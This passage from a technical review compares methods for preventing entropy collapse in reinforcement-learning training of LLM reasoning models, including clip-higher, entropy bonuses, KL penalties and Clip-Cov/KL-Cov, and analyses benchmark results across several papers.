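The rare token's probability can rise more than under clip-higher, while the 60% token's can rise less than under the default. The new limit also caps the 90% token's probability, which the fixed limits could not do.

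When they trained with the flexible upper limit, entropy rose steadily but performance declined, so they use it for only part of the run. They also designed a flexible lower limit that reduces entropy. It lets training further reduce the probability of unlikely tokens from failed responses, while restricting reductions for likely ones. One schedule starts with the flexible upper limit, gradually returns it to 0.2 by the halfway point, and then introduces the flexible lower limit. Another lets entropy fall first, raises it before it collapses, and lowers it again at the end.

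A third schedule addresses the objection that clip-higher has no entropy target. It switches to the entropy-raising limits when entropy drops to 20% of its starting value, and to the entropy-lowering limits when entropy exceeds a ceiling that declines over the run. Entropy then oscillates within a narrowing band.

Chen and colleagues tested the schedules on two 7-billion-parameter models. Halfway through training, the versions of Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained with different methods had similar accuracy on a single attempt, but those trained with the schedules solved more problems when given 32 attempts. By the end, the first schedule gave higher accuracy than clip-higher on all six benchmarks for that model, but results for Qwen2.5-7B were mixed. The schedules also need more tuning than clip-higher. When they varied the length of the first phase from 30% to 60% of the run, an even split worked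 best. With a shorter first phase, entropy started to fall before it had risen enough, and with a longer one the model converged too quickly afterwards.

*What are Key Factors for Updates in RL for LLM Reasoning?* instead sets a separate clipping range for each band of token probabilities and makes the range wider where the ratios vary more. This brought the share of clipped tokens below 20% in every band.

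Other methods keep some of the gradient after a token passes the limit. SAPO, described in *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026), shrinks the gradient smoothly as the ratio moves away from 1. GClip, from *Dynamic Rollout Editing for Reducing Overthinking in RL-Trained Reasoning Models* (2026), clips the ratio's value but still lets a gradient through. If a token from a successful response has a ratio of 1.5 and the limit is 1.2, its log-probability gradient has a weight of 1.5 without clipping, 0 with standard clipping and 1.2 with GClip.

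Preserving gradients does not necessarily preserve entropy, however, because GClip also preserves them for tokens from failed responses. If such a token's ratio has dropped to 0.5 and the lower limit is 0.8, GClip pushes its probability down with a weight of 0.8, compared with 0.5 without clipping. According to Park and colleagues' analysis, that extra push on unlikely tokens should lower entropy. To keep entropy up, a method would have to preserve the gradients of rare successes without strengthening the penalties on rare failures.

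## Intervention experiments: entropy bonuses and covariance-based clipping

Unlike clip-higher, an *entropy bonus* acts on entropy directly by adding it to the training objective. Such bonuses are standard elsewhere in reinforcement learning, but Cui and colleagues could not get one to improve a language model. They instead designed Clip-Cov and KL-Cov, which limit the updates from a small number of tokens with high covariance scores.

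### What a bonus rewards

With the bonus, training maximizes

$$J(\theta) = J_{\text{GRPO}}(\theta) + \alpha\, H(\pi_\theta)$$

where $H$ is the average token entropy and the coefficient $\alpha$ sets how much entropy is worth compared with reward.

An entropy bonus rewards any increase in entropy, whether or not the tokens that gain probability make sense. Suppose that at some position the model gives 90% to one sensible token, 9% to a sensible alternative, and the last 1% spread evenly over 10,000 nonsensical tokens. The entropy is 0.45 nats, and the nonsensical tokens supply 31% of it. Moving a little probability from the first token to the alternative raises entropy by 2.3 nats per unit of probability moved, compared with 13.7 for moving it to the nonsensical tokens.

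An entropy bonus can raise nonsense tokens along with the useful alternative because a language model computes all its logits from one internal state, so an update can raise thousands of unlikely tokens together. If each logit could be adjusted independently, this would matter little. The entropy gradient for each logit includes the token's own probability as a factor, so it would push the alternative's logit about 13,000 times harder than that of any single nonsense token. The simplest change that raises many unlikely tokens together shrinks every gap between logits, much like raising the sampling temperature. Shrinking the gaps by a sixth raises the alternative's probability from 9% to 12% and the nonsense tokens' combined probability from 1% to 9%. In a response of several thousand tokens, even a much smaller increase would add many chances of sampling a nonsense token.

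Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PAEC*, make the same objection and add that much of a response consists of formatting and connecting phrases, where extra randomness seldom leads to a different solution.

### Fixed coefficients

Cui and colleagues tried four coefficients. The *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025), which describes a family of open reasoning models, reports tests of five on a 7-billion-parameter model that had already been through one stage of reinforcement learning. The table shows what happened to entropy.

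| Coefficient | Cui and colleagues | Skywork |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.0001 | Little effect | Fell towards zero |
| 0.0005 | – | Exploded |
| 0.001 | Little effect | Exploded |
| 0.005 | Held steady | Exploded |
| 0.01 | Exploded | Exploded |

Of the settings Cui and colleagues tested, only an entropy bonus coefficient of 0.005 held entropy steady, and the model trained with it scored no better than their other baselines. None of the five coefficients tested on the Skywork model worked. The Skywork researchers also used a coefficient of 0.001 on two sets of mathematics problems, with everything else unchanged. Entropy fell steadily on one set and rose steadily on the other.

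A likely reason is that the rewards' downward pull on entropy weakens as more groups earn identical rewards, while the bonus still applies to all of those groups' tokens. A coefficient that balances the rewards early in training can therefore be much too strong later. Cao, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Semantic and Token Entropy for LLM Reasoning*, also saw entropy explode when they added a bonus directly to GRPO.

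Fixed bonuses did help in some of the Skywork experiments. In preliminary runs, a coefficient of 0.005 prevented collapse better than 0.001 and gave higher test scores. But the right coefficient for one model and dataset doesn't reliably work for others.

### Staying close to the starting model

Developers can also keep entropy from falling by penalizing the trained model's distance from the starting model, which usually has high entropy. They usually measure this distance with the *KL divergence*, which is zero when two models give every token the same probability and grows as their probabilities differ.

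Cui and colleagues found that this penalty kept entropy stable but made the model perform worse. In a second stage of training, the Skywork researchers found that the penalty, with a coefficient of 0.001, pulled the policy back towards the starting model until the distance between them was close to zero, and accuracy on AIME 2024 stopped improving. They did not use the penalty for any of their released models.

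The penalty preserves the starting model's mistakes along with its variety, and in the ModeBench experiments it helped little when that model had little variety. A model presumably has to move far from its starting point to do well on hard competition problems.

### An adaptive coefficient

The *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* proposes adjusting the coefficient during training. Developers choose a target entropy $H^*$ and a step size $\Delta$. At training step $k$, with current entropy $H_k$, the coefficient is

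$$\alpha_k = c_k\,\mathbf{1}[H_k \le H^*], \qquad c_{k+1} = \begin{cases} c_k + \Delta & \text{if } H_k < H^* \\ c_k - \Delta & \text{if } H_k > H^* \end{cases}$$

with $c_0 = 0$. The researchers used a target of 0.2 nats and a step of 0.005. If entropy stays below the target for three steps, $c$ rises to 0.005, 0.010 and 0.015. As fixed coefficients, values like these made entropy explode. Here the bonus switches off as soon as entropy exceeds 0.2, so a large coefficient lasts only as long as entropy is too low.

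Taken literally, the rule lowers $c$ at every step while entropy is above the target. After 100 such steps from the start of training, $c$ would be −0.5, and when entropy dropped below 0.2, the bonus would push it down further. The researchers state elsewhere that $\alpha$ is never negative, so their software presumably keeps $c$ from going below zero.

They tested the rule on a run with four updates per batch, in which entropy had collapsed and test scores had stalled. With the adaptive bonus, entropy did not collapse and test scores were higher. But entropy was still unstable, and they recommend the method only for one or two updates per batch. They suspect that the bonus raises the probability of unintended tokens because it covers the whole vocabulary. Clip-higher was also sensitive to its upper limit in this setting. Limits of 0.25 and 0.265 prevented collapse, but at the usual 0.28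 entropy rose sharply and test scores did not improve.

Jin and colleagues used the same rule in the run that kept entropy near its starting value and ended with about the same average accuracy as GRPO. The rule controls only average token entropy, which can stay high even if the model's reasoning methods don't vary.

### Bonuses at selected positions

Yang and colleagues' method, Position-Aware Entropy Calibration (PAEC), applies the bonus mainly where the model has a close choice between plausible tokens. At each position, it keeps the most likely tokens until their combined probability reaches 85%, discards the rest and rescales. The entropy $H'$ of what remains ignores nonsense tokens, so they can't earn a bonus. Each position then gets a score, which simplifies to

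$$s = \frac{H'}{\log n} + 0.3\cdot\frac{2p_2}{p_1+p_2}$$

where $n$ is the number of tokens kept, and $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the probabilities of the two most likely. The first term is 1 when the kept tokens are equally likely, and the fraction in the second is 1 when the top two are tied.

A steep S-shaped function turns the score into a weight between 0 and 1, with a weight of one half at the 80th percentile of scores in the response. If that percentile is 0.9, a 60/40 choice between two tokens gets a weight of 0.98 and an 80/20 choice gets 0.33. The bonus rewards the weighted average entropy $\bar H$:

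$$J = J_{\text{GRPO}} + \alpha\,\bar H - \lambda\,\big[\max(0,\ H_{\text{low}} - \bar H)\big]^2$$

The last term adds a floor, $H_{\text{low}}$, set to a fixed fraction of the average $\bar H$ over the first four training steps. With the paper's settings of $\alpha = 0.0008$ and $\lambda = 0.004$, this term doubles the upward push on $\bar H$ when $\bar H$ is 0.1 nats below $H_{\text{low}}$.

When a single token has at least 85% of the probability, the cutoff keeps only that token, so $H'$ is zero and neither the bonus nor the floor has any gradient at that position. PAEC can therefore slow a token's rise to 85%, but it can't directly lower the token's probability after that.

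Yang and colleagues compared PAEC with a uniform bonus that had the same coefficient. The scores are averages over five mathematics benchmarks. The model answered each problem 8 to 32 times, and only its most common answer counted toward the score.

| Model | GRPO | Uniform bonus | PAEC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 35.5% | 37.0% | 41.6% |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 71.9% | 69.7% | 75.2% |
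| Llama3.1-8B | 7.9% | 7.4% | 10.9% |

The uniform bonus did worse than plain GRPO on two of the three models, while PAEC did best on all three. PAEC's 6.1-point gain over GRPO on the smallest model is less reliable than it looks, because nearly all of it comes from solving nine more problems across three 30-problem AIME exams. The average accuracy of a single response rose only from 30.3% to 32.7%.

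Selectivity does seem to matter. When Yang and colleagues lowered the threshold to the 30th percentile, which spreads the bonus over many more positions, the smallest model scored 36.6%, about the same as with the uniform bonus. Removing the weights gave 38.3%, and removing the floor gave 38.8%. But at the same coefficient, PAEC gives a fully weighted position two to three times the push of a uniform bonus, because it divides by the sum of the weights, which averaged between 0.32 and 0.45 per position.

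The highly weighted tokens included "Therefore", "Since", "Let" and "implies". These often come just before a new step, but are also the kind of connective Papamichalis and Ruane classed as scaffolding. When "Therefore" and "Since" are about equally likely, the choice between them may not affect the solution method. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their score does not measure how much a position influences the rest of the response.

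### A covariance score for each token

Cui and colleagues gave up on bonuses and turned to the tokens that contribute most to the covariance between probability and advantage, which their theory holds responsible for falling entropy. They score each token $y_i$ in a batch by

$$C_i = \Big(\log \pi(y_i) - \overline{\log \pi}\Big)\Big(A_i - \overline{A}\Big)$$

where the bars are averages over all tokens in the batch. The average of the scores is the batch covariance. A token scores above zero if it is likelier than average and comes from a correct response, or if it is less likely than average and comes from a wrong one.

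The table gives the scores at the first training step of Qwen2.5-7B. The last column is each group's mean score multiplied by its share of tokens.

| Tokens | Mean score | Contribution to the overall mean |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Top 0.02% | 5.654 | 0.0011 |
| Top 0.2% | 3.112 | 0.0062 |
| Top 2% | 1.385 | 0.028 |
| Top 20% | 0.351 | 0.070 |
| Top 50% | 0.152 | 0.076 |
| All | 0.003 | 0.003 |

The last column suggests that the top tokens matter because positive and negative scores nearly cancel, leaving an overall mean of 0.003 that small changes can shift substantially. The top 0.02% of tokens supply only about 1.5% of what the top half contributes, but removing the top 0.2% would change the mean from +0.003 to about −0.003. Cui and colleagues instead conclude that a few outliers dominate the collapse.

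This would explain how an intervention on so few tokens can change the course of entropy throughout training. Those tokens need not be special, since removing the same amount of positive covariance elsewhere should work as well. Hao and colleagues found that batch covariance only roughly predicts actual changes in entropy.

### Clip-Cov and KL-Cov

*Clip-Cov* removes a random selection of high-scoring tokens, those with scores between 1 and 5, from the gradient. It removes 0.02% of all tokens in the batch. Each update in Cui and colleagues' runs used 256 responses. If these averaged 1,000 tokens, Clip-Cov would drop about 50 of 256,000.

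Clip-Cov's upper bound of 5 is below the average score of the top 0.02% of tokens, so it excludes many of the most extreme tokens. It selects instead from a much larger pool. Judging by the table, roughly 1% of tokens scored above 1, in which case Clip-Cov would drop about one eligible token in fifty.

*KL-Cov* takes the highest-scoring tokens without any random choice: the top 0.2% for the 7-billion-parameter model and the top 0.02% for the 32-billion one. It keeps their updates but adds a penalty for moving away from the model that sampled the responses. Each selected token contributes

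$$r_i A_i - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_{\text{old}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta\big)$$

to the objective, where $r_i$ is the importance ratio, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ the KL divergence and $\beta = 1$. Unlike the penalty on distance from the starting model, this one covers few tokens and starts afresh with every batch, so the policy can still travel far over a whole run.

In the paper's pseudo-code, the penalty is the absolute change in the token's log-probability. Its gradient with respect to that log-probability has magnitude 1 and opposes the reward term's gradient, which has magnitude $r|A|$. A token from a wrong response with an advantage of −0.77 therefore stays close to its sampling probability. A token with an advantage of −2.65 still becomes less likely, but more slowly than it would without the penalty.

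KL-Cov's penalty has no effect on the first update after sampling, because the policy is still the one that generated the samples. KL-Cov therefore needs several updates per batch, whereas Clip-Cov works from the first. KL-Cov also omits the usual clipping of importance ratios. Removing that clipping slightly raised final entropy in Jin and colleagues' runs, so its absence may explain a little of KL-Cov's effect.

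### Results

Cui and colleagues trained two Qwen2.5 models on DAPO's mathematics problems, with eight responses per prompt and eight updates per batch. They tested the models on seven benchmarks. The last column is the unweighted mean of the seven scores, which differs from the averages in the paper.

| Model and method | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | Reported average | Plain mean |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
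| 7B, GRPO | 21.2 | 9.6 | 38.6 | 39.1 |
| 7B, clip-higher | 18.1 | 11.5 | 38.8 | 39.8 |
| 7B, Clip-Cov | 22.1 | 15.8 | 40.4 | 41.7 |
| 7B, KL-Cov | 22.6 | 12.9 | 40.6 | 41.1 |
| 32B, GRPO | 21.8 | 16.2 | 45.8 | 45.2 |
| 32B, clip-higher | 35.6 | 22.3 | 47.2 | 46.5 |
| 32B, Clip-Cov | 32.3 | 22.7 | 50.3 | 50.6 |
| 32B, KL-Cov | 36.8 | 30.8 | 52.2 | 51.6 |

Clip-Cov and KL-Cov both beat GRPO and clip-higher on either average. On the smaller model, they gain only about 2 points over GRPO, and Clip-Cov scores higher than KL-Cov on the plain mean but lower on the other average.

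On the larger model, KL-Cov's reported average was 6.4 points higher than GRPO's, with gains of 15.0 points on AIME 2024 and 14.6 on AIME 2025. Cui and colleagues suggest that a bigger model has more ability from pretraining for exploration to uncover. Clip-higher alone, a simpler method, gained 13.8 points on AIME 2024, nearly as much as KL-Cov. Its average was lower because it scored 7 points below GRPO on MATH-500, an easier benchmark. Clip-Cov's average depends heavily on OlympiadBench, another set of competition problems, where it scored 57.2 against 43.6 for GRPO.

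Both methods controlled entropy as intended. Once entropy under GRPO had levelled off, entropy under KL-Cov was more than ten times as high. Dropping more tokens raised entropy under Clip-Cov, and a larger $\beta$ raised it under KL-Cov, which had smoother entropy curves. But Cui and colleagues found no relationship between the entropy they set and the model's performance. This fits poorly with their argument that performance stalls because entropy runs out, since more entropy should have helped, at least up to a point, if more exploration were the whole benefit.

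Both methods also depend on differences in reward, because the scores are close to zero when all responses to a prompt fail. Yu and colleagues observed this with Clip-Cov on a 7-billion-parameter model. The model's accuracy on MATH500 fell from 60.8% at step 3,600 to 0.2% at step 4,000, as its responses reached the length limit without giving an answer. Around that time, most updates contained neither a reward signal nor any token for Clip-Cov to drop, so neither counteracted the decline. Yu and colleagues do not claim that Clip-Cov caused the failure.

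### Which tokens score above 1

The usual explanation of Clip-Cov is that it keeps training from reinforcing tokens the model already favors. Cui and colleagues suggest this in verl's *Recipe* (2025), a documentation page of their training software, where they write that likely actions with high advantages lower entropy, so the methods restrict high-covariance tokens. *Falcon Perception-HD* (2026), which describes a vision model trained with Clip-Cov, gives a similar explanation for a small gain in accuracy: Clip-Cov supposedly stops the model from sharpening on responses that earned a high reward only because the reference answer was wrong.

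The lower bound of 1 makes this explanation doubtful. A log-probability can't exceed zero, so a likely token can't be far above the average, but an unlikely one can be far below it. How much this matters depends on the average log-probability, which on fresh samples equals minus the entropy. Jin and colleagues measured a starting entropy of 0.366 nats for Qwen2.5-Math-7B. I assume the same value here, along with groups of eight and an average advantage of zero.

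The log-probability of a token from a correct response is then at most 0.366 above the average. In a group of eight, the largest possible advantage is 2.65, which a response gets when it is the only correct one. The token's score is therefore at most 0.366 × 2.65 = 0.97, which is below the bound, so under these assumptions Clip-Cov never drops a token from a correct response. The table shows which tokens from wrong responses it can drop.

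| Correct responses out of 8 | Highest score in a correct response | Advantage if wrong | Probability of eligible tokens in wrong responses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.97 | −0.38 | 0.0001% to 4.9% |
| 3 | 0.47 | −0.77 | 0.11% to 19% |
| 4 | 0.37 | −1.00 | 0.47% to 26% |
| 7 | 0.14 | −2.65 | 10% to 48% |

For example, in a group with three correct responses, a token with a probability of 99% in a correct response scores 0.46. A token with a probability of 10% in a wrong response scores 1.50, and only the second token is eligible.

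The likeliest tokens in a lone success score only slightly below 1. An average entropy of 0.38 nats would raise them above 1, and Qwen2.5-7B, which Cui and colleagues trained, may have started with higher entropy than the model Jin and colleagues measured. A slightly negative average advantage, which can arise if wrong responses are longer than correct ones, would also raise them above 1. Likely tokens are so common that they could then make up a large share of those dropped. Larger groups also raise the maximum score. With 16 responses, a lone success has an advantage of 3.87 and its tokens can score up to 1.42.

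*What Broke & Why* reports a run with the same Clip-Cov settings in which entropy stayed higher, settling between about 0.64 and 0.73 nats. At 0.7 nats, likely tokens in the only correct response in a group of eight could score up to 1.85. The conclusion is firmer in a run where entropy falls, because at 0.1 nats no token from a correct response in such a group could score above 0.26.

The argument needs weaker assumptions for KL-Cov, because KL-Cov selects the tokens with the highest scores. In Cui and colleagues' first training step, the top 0.2% of tokens had a mean score of 3.11. With groups of eight, a token from a correct response could reach that score only if the average entropy were about 1.2 nats. Reaching 5.65, the mean of the top 0.02%, would require an average entropy of 2.1 nats.

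### What this means for the usual explanation

If the calculation is right, Clip-Cov and KL-Cov mostly limit the penalty on unlikely tokens in wrong responses. They would then act more like a tighter lower clipping limit than a limit on reinforcing confident, correct responses. This should still raise entropy, because it weakens what Hao and colleagues call *suppression*. *A Gradient Perspective on RLVR Stability and Winner Advantage Policy Optimization* also finds that penalizing these tokens reduces entropy and that restricting such updates increases it, though in its experiments the extra entropy contributed to training collapse.

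Measurements by Yu and colleagues fit this reading. They computed similar scores for models trained with several methods and measured the share of the positive total that came from the top 1% of tokens. Excluding the failed run, this share was 5–18% in correct responses and 70–99% in wrong ones, so the positive total was much more concentrated in a few tokens when the response was wrong. The shares show only concentration within each group, because the cutoff was set separately for correct and wrong responses. The researchers also note that large positive covariance can come from unlikely tokens with negative advantages.

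Some of the tokens that Clip-Cov drops would have had little effect on entropy. If the model chooses among ten equally likely tokens, each has a probability of 10% and scores 1.50 in the example above, but pushing one of them down has almost no first-order effect on entropy. A token's probability can be low relative to the batch average because the model made an unusual choice or because it had many plausible options, and the score doesn't distinguish these cases. In the second case, dropping the token would keep those options open after a failure.

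Jin and colleagues instead favor the explanation that reinforcing correct responses drives the collapse. When they randomly dropped a small share of tokens with positive advantages, final entropy rose from 0.018 to 0.058 nats, so weakening the reinforcement of correct responses also raises entropy. Clip-Cov had a larger effect in the same setting, with a final entropy of 0.209 nats. But the groups contained 16 responses, and early in training, high-probability tokens from the only correct response in a group could pass Clip-Cov's lower bound. We therefore cannot tell from this comparison which kind of token was responsible. Recording each dropped token's probability and the sign of its advantage would settle the question without extra training runs.

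The answer affects whether these methods can weaken an early strategy's dominance. In the 16/64 example, the digit-striking response has an advantage of +1.29, so its tokens can score at most 0.47 under the same assumptions. Clip-Cov leaves all of them in the update, and the invalid step is reinforced as much as it would be under ordinary GRPO. Clip-Cov can instead protect an unusual step in one of the five wrong responses. That step then keeps a better chance of appearing again, whether it began a sound method that later failed because of an arithmetic error or was itself the mistake.

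## Comparisons of the remedies under the same conditions

Hao and colleagues report an average accuracy of 44.4% for KL-Cov, while Xu and colleagues report 50.5% for the same method, starting model and six mathematics benchmarks. Differences in how research groups train and test models can therefore be larger than the effect of a remedy. For a fair comparison, one group needs to run all the remedies with the same model, data and tests. Several groups have done this, but each was also introducing its own method.

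### One model and four updates per batch

Jin and colleagues ran the widest comparison, using Qwen2.5-Math-7B and responses of up to 4,096 tokens. For each method they chose the checkpoint that did best on AIME 2025, then sampled 64 responses to every test problem. Accuracy and pass@64 are averages over five mathematics benchmarks. All rows except the last used four updates per batch.

| Method | Final entropy | Accuracy on one attempt | Pass@64 |
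| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GRPO | 0.018 | 45.0% | 71.3% |
| Clip-higher | 0.539 | 44.0% | 73.8% |
| Adaptive bonus, target 0.366 | 0.309 | 45.4% | 73.8% |
| Clip-Cov | 0.209 | 45.0% | 75.8% |
| KL-Cov | 0.197 | 43.5% | 74.4% |
| Random dropping (control) | 0.058 | 44.9% | 73.1% |
| GRPO, one update per batch | 0.118 | 44.1% | 74.4% |

The four remedies ended with 11 to 30 times as much entropy as GRPO. Accuracy on a single attempt barely changed, while pass@64 rose by 2.5 to 4.6 points. The entropy figures come from the last training step and the scores from the chosen checkpoint, so they may belong to slightly different models.

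The gain in pass@64 also appears on benchmarks larger than the AIME exams, so it is not just luck on small tests where one problem is worth 3.3 points. Within 64 attempts, the untrained model solved 478 of the 500 problems in MATH500, the GRPO model 454 and the Clip-Cov model 479. On Minerva's 272 problems, the counts were 164, 151 and 170. The GRPO model had lost the ability to solve some problems that the untrained model could solve, while the Clip-Cov model solved about as many as the untrained model or more.

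But so did GRPO with one update per batch and no remedy. It solved 484 and 175 of these problems, and its average pass@64 was about level with KL-Cov's and behind only Clip-Cov's. It ended with lower entropy than any of the four remedies. In this experiment, the remedies mostly recovered the performance lost to the extra updates.

The random-dropping control ignores as many tokens as Clip-Cov but picks them at random from responses with positive advantages. Its accuracy was within 0.1 points of Clip-Cov's, but its gain in pass@64 was about two-fifths as large. Choosing tokens by covariance may therefore improve pass@64, but it made no visible difference to accuracy.

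The control may also indicate how much results vary by chance. If it dropped a share of tokens close to the 0.02% that Cui and colleagues used, or about one in 5,000, it should hardly have changed the average update. Its 1.9-point gain over GRPO could then be mostly noise. Jin and colleagues report no repeated runs that would settle this.

Outside mathematics, the remedies did worse than GRPO. On the programming benchmark LiveCodeBench, GRPO scored 12.4% and the four remedies scored between 5.9% and 7.9%. Part of the gap may come from sampling, since a model with more entropy picks unlikely tokens more often and one bad token can break a program. With 64 attempts (pass@64), the gap nearly disappeared. On the instruction-following test IF-Eval, however, all four remedies had a lower pass@64 than GRPO.

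Two other methods in the same experiment show that accuracy and entropy are only loosely connected. Jin and colleagues' own method, Positive-Advantage Reweighting, gives successful responses less weight when entropy is below a target of 0.2 and more when it is above. It had the highest accuracy, 45.7%, and a final entropy of 0.187. A method that increases the advantages of tokens at uncertain positions, intended to encourage exploration, reached 45.5%, but its final entropy was 0.017, lower than GRPO's. Hao and colleagues explain that updates at uncertain positions change entropy the most, so enlarging them speeds up any rise or fall in entropy already under way.

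Jin and colleagues tested only their own method on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. It raised final entropy from 0.038 to 0.195, but accuracy barely changed, from 21.4% to 21.6%. Pass@64 had improved with Qwen, but here it went from 57.4% to 57.1%.

### The remedies as baselines in other papers

Hao and colleagues and Xu and colleagues each estimated how individual tokens affect entropy, used those estimates to build a new method, and compared it with several of the same remedies as baselines. STEER, from Hao and colleagues, gives less weight to tokens predicted to change entropy a lot in either direction. OPEFO, from Xu and colleagues, strengthens updates that should raise entropy and weakens those that should lower it, until the two balance.

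The table shows how many percentage points each method's average accuracy is above or below that of GRPO in the same paper. The first three columns are for Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The benchmarks overlap but are not identical. Jin and colleagues used five, and the other two groups used six.

| Method | Jin and colleagues | Hao and colleagues | Xu and colleagues | Xu and colleagues, Qwen3-4B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
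| Fixed entropy bonus | – | +0.3 | +2.3 | +3.2 |
| Clip-higher | −1.0 | +0.5 | +4.3 | +4.3 |
| Clip-Cov | 0.0 | +1.5 | +5.2 | +5.4 |
| KL-Cov | −1.5 | +0.2 | +5.0 | +5.4 |
| One update per batch, no remedy | −0.9 | – | +4.6 | +5.3 |
| The group's own method | +0.7 | +4.4 | +6.9 | +7.1 |

(The last column uses means of the six benchmark scores, because the averages that Xu and colleagues print for Clip-Cov and KL-Cov do not match those scores.)

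Each group's own method ranks first in that group's column. The new methods may be better, but the baselines were also at a disadvantage because both groups took their settings from the original papers instead of tuning them. Xu and colleagues gave the fixed bonus a coefficient of 0.01. Entropy had already exploded at that value in tests by Cui and colleagues and by the Skywork team, and it did so again here after about 400 steps.

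The ranking of the borrowed remedies is more trustworthy because none of these groups invented them. Clip-Cov beat clip-higher by about one point in all four columns. It did not always beat GRPO, averaging 41.2% against GRPO's 42.9% when Hao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-14B.

Plain GRPO with one update per batch again did well in Xu and colleagues' runs, coming within 0.6 points of Clip-Cov on both models. Each batch took 149 seconds, compared with 158 with eight updates. Entropy collapsed with both one and eight updates, so the collapse itself can't explain why eight updates scored 4.6 points lower. The comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of the number of updates, because the single-update runs also used a learning rate 2.8 times as high to compensate.

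Extra attempts helped the remedies less here than in Jin and colleagues' experiment. Averaged over four benchmarks, pass@32 was 71.1% for GRPO, 70.7% for clip-higher, 72.4% for both Clip-Cov and KL-Cov, and 66.6% for the fixed bonus. Small differences in these results need caution because in one table the bonus has a lower pass@16 than pass@8 on AIME 2024, which is impossible if both come from the same responses.

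### A longer run

Luo and colleagues compare their method, STARE, with many remedies, but for Qwen2.5-Math-7B they copied the remedies' scores from other papers. They compare STARE under the same conditions only with a strengthened version of GRPO that makes one update per batch and has no entropy control. This baseline averaged 49.1%, above the copied scores for KL-Cov (46.4%) and DAPO (47.2%).

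When entropy is below 0.3, STARE adds 10% to the weight of the most surprising tokens in successful responses. It averaged 54.4%. The baseline's accuracy on the AIME exams stopped improving around step 1,000, as its entropy approached zero, while STARE's kept rising until step 5,000. STARE also gained 5.9 points on a 14-billion-parameter model and 4.6 on a 32-billion-parameter one.

Luo and colleagues tested eight variants that adjust different groups of tokens, some from successful responses and some from failed ones. All eight kept entropy from collapsing and beat the baseline on AIME 2024, by 2.5 to 7.1 points. Since the variants act on different tokens, entropy is a plausible common cause. This is the best evidence in any of these comparisons that keeping entropy up improves accuracy. Without the 0.3 target, however, entropy settled too high and training suffered.

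Some benefits may appear in a run of 5,000 steps but not in shorter ones. Jin and colleagues' single-update run lasted about 400 steps, less than half as long as Luo and colleagues' baseline took to level off. Nobody has compared clip-higher, an adaptive bonus and the covariance methods over thousands of steps with everything else equal.

### Why the results differ from the original Clip-Cov paper

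On a 7-billion-parameter model, KL-Cov beat GRPO by 2.0 points in Cui and colleagues' tests but trailed it by 1.5 points in Jin and colleagues' tests. The number of updates per batch may explain much of the difference. Jin and colleagues made four updates per batch, while Cui and colleagues made eight, as did Xu and colleagues.

In Xu and colleagues' runs, eight updates instead of one reduced accuracy by about five points, and most of the remedies raised it by about the same amount. In Jin and colleagues' runs with Qwen, four updates did not reduce accuracy but lowered pass@64 by three points, and the remedies' benefit was also in pass@64. How much a remedy helps may therefore depend on how much damage repeated updates have done. The Llama results don't fit this pattern, because four updates reduced accuracy by 4.7 points and Jin and colleagues' method for raising entropy recovered almost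 none of that loss.

Cui and colleagues trained general-purpose Qwen2.5 models, whereas the comparisons above mostly used a version already given extra training in mathematics. Cui and colleagues reported their largest gains on the 32-billion-parameter model, and none of the later comparisons tested Clip-Cov or KL-Cov at that size.

Response length seems less important. Xu and colleagues allowed 3,000 tokens for the mathematics model and 8,000 for Qwen3-4B, and the remedies' gains were nearly the same for both. The two models differ in other ways, so the comparison is only a rough check.

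The sampling method used in testing can also favor or penalize high entropy. Jin and colleagues sampled from the full distribution, while Xu and colleagues used a top-p of 0.7, which keeps only the most likely tokens needed to reach a combined probability of 70%. If a model gives two tokens probabilities of 80% and 20%, it picks the less likely one a fifth of the time under full sampling and never under a top-p of 0.7. If a model is trained to keep its entropy high, that entropy therefore lowers its accuracy much more in Jin and colleagues' tests than in Xu and colleagues'.

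Some of the differences are probably due to chance. Hao and colleagues averaged two runs for their main results, while Jin and colleagues and Xu and colleagues do not report variation between runs. One of Xu and colleagues' experiments was nearly a repeat, because it changed token weights by only 0.1% in single-update training. The average score was 49.8%, compared with 50.1% without the change, but the scores on AIME 2024 differed by 2.6 points. A one-point difference in the average may therefore be real, but a difference of two or three points on a single AIME exam is very weak evidence that one remedy is better.

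Xu and colleagues also chose each method's checkpoint by its average score on the test benchmarks. This inflates all the scores, especially for methods whose performance fluctuates or collapses late in training.

### A search agent's failed fixes

*Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training: What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026) describes the same remedies from the perspective of someone trying to rescue a training run. The agent answered questions by querying a search tool. In its first version, entropy fell from 0.188 to 0.070 over 250 steps. The agent kept proposing the same queries, the responses in each group earned similar rewards, and learning stalled, although nothing crashed.

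The second and third versions added a fixed entropy bonus. Entropy still collapsed when the coefficient was small, and the agent's output became incoherent when it was large. The fourth used clip-higher, which only delayed the collapse. The fifth used Clip-Cov and performed best of the five. Verma still considers clip-higher necessary, but not sufficient.

The account is useful because it comes from a task other than mathematics and reports failures that papers usually leave out. It is weaker as a comparison because the entropy control may not have been the only change; the book also describes reworking the reward over five versions of the agent. The published entropy curves are also interpolated from a few logged values.

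Verma reports that the early checkpoints were chosen on about 36 questions, which gives a margin of error of about 16 percentage points. On 500 questions, the margin was 4.4 points and the best scores were 7 to 11 points lower. The Clip-Cov version still ranked first, but its overall accuracy was 30.8% in one evaluation and 23.1% in another, and Verma had not worked out which was right.

### Controls in published training recipes

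Developers report using different methods. DAPO uses clip-higher, the Skywork team used an adaptive bonus, and Falcon Perception-HD was trained with Clip-Cov. When Jin and colleagues ran DAPO in their own setting, it reached 44.0% accuracy and 73.2% pass@64, no better than clip-higher alone.

In the 2025 report on QwenLong-L1.5, a model for long documents, Jin and colleagues describe a control that uses the current entropy to determine when to ignore responses with negative advantages. Training without those responses lowers entropy, so the control would be useful mainly when entropy is too high. Developers of long-document models may therefore face excessive entropy, whereas clip-higher and Clip-Cov address entropy that falls too low.

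These reports show which methods developers chose, but this is weak evidence that those methods are best, because a team that finds a stable recipe has little reason to use computing time to test every alternative.

### The reasoning behind the extra solved problems

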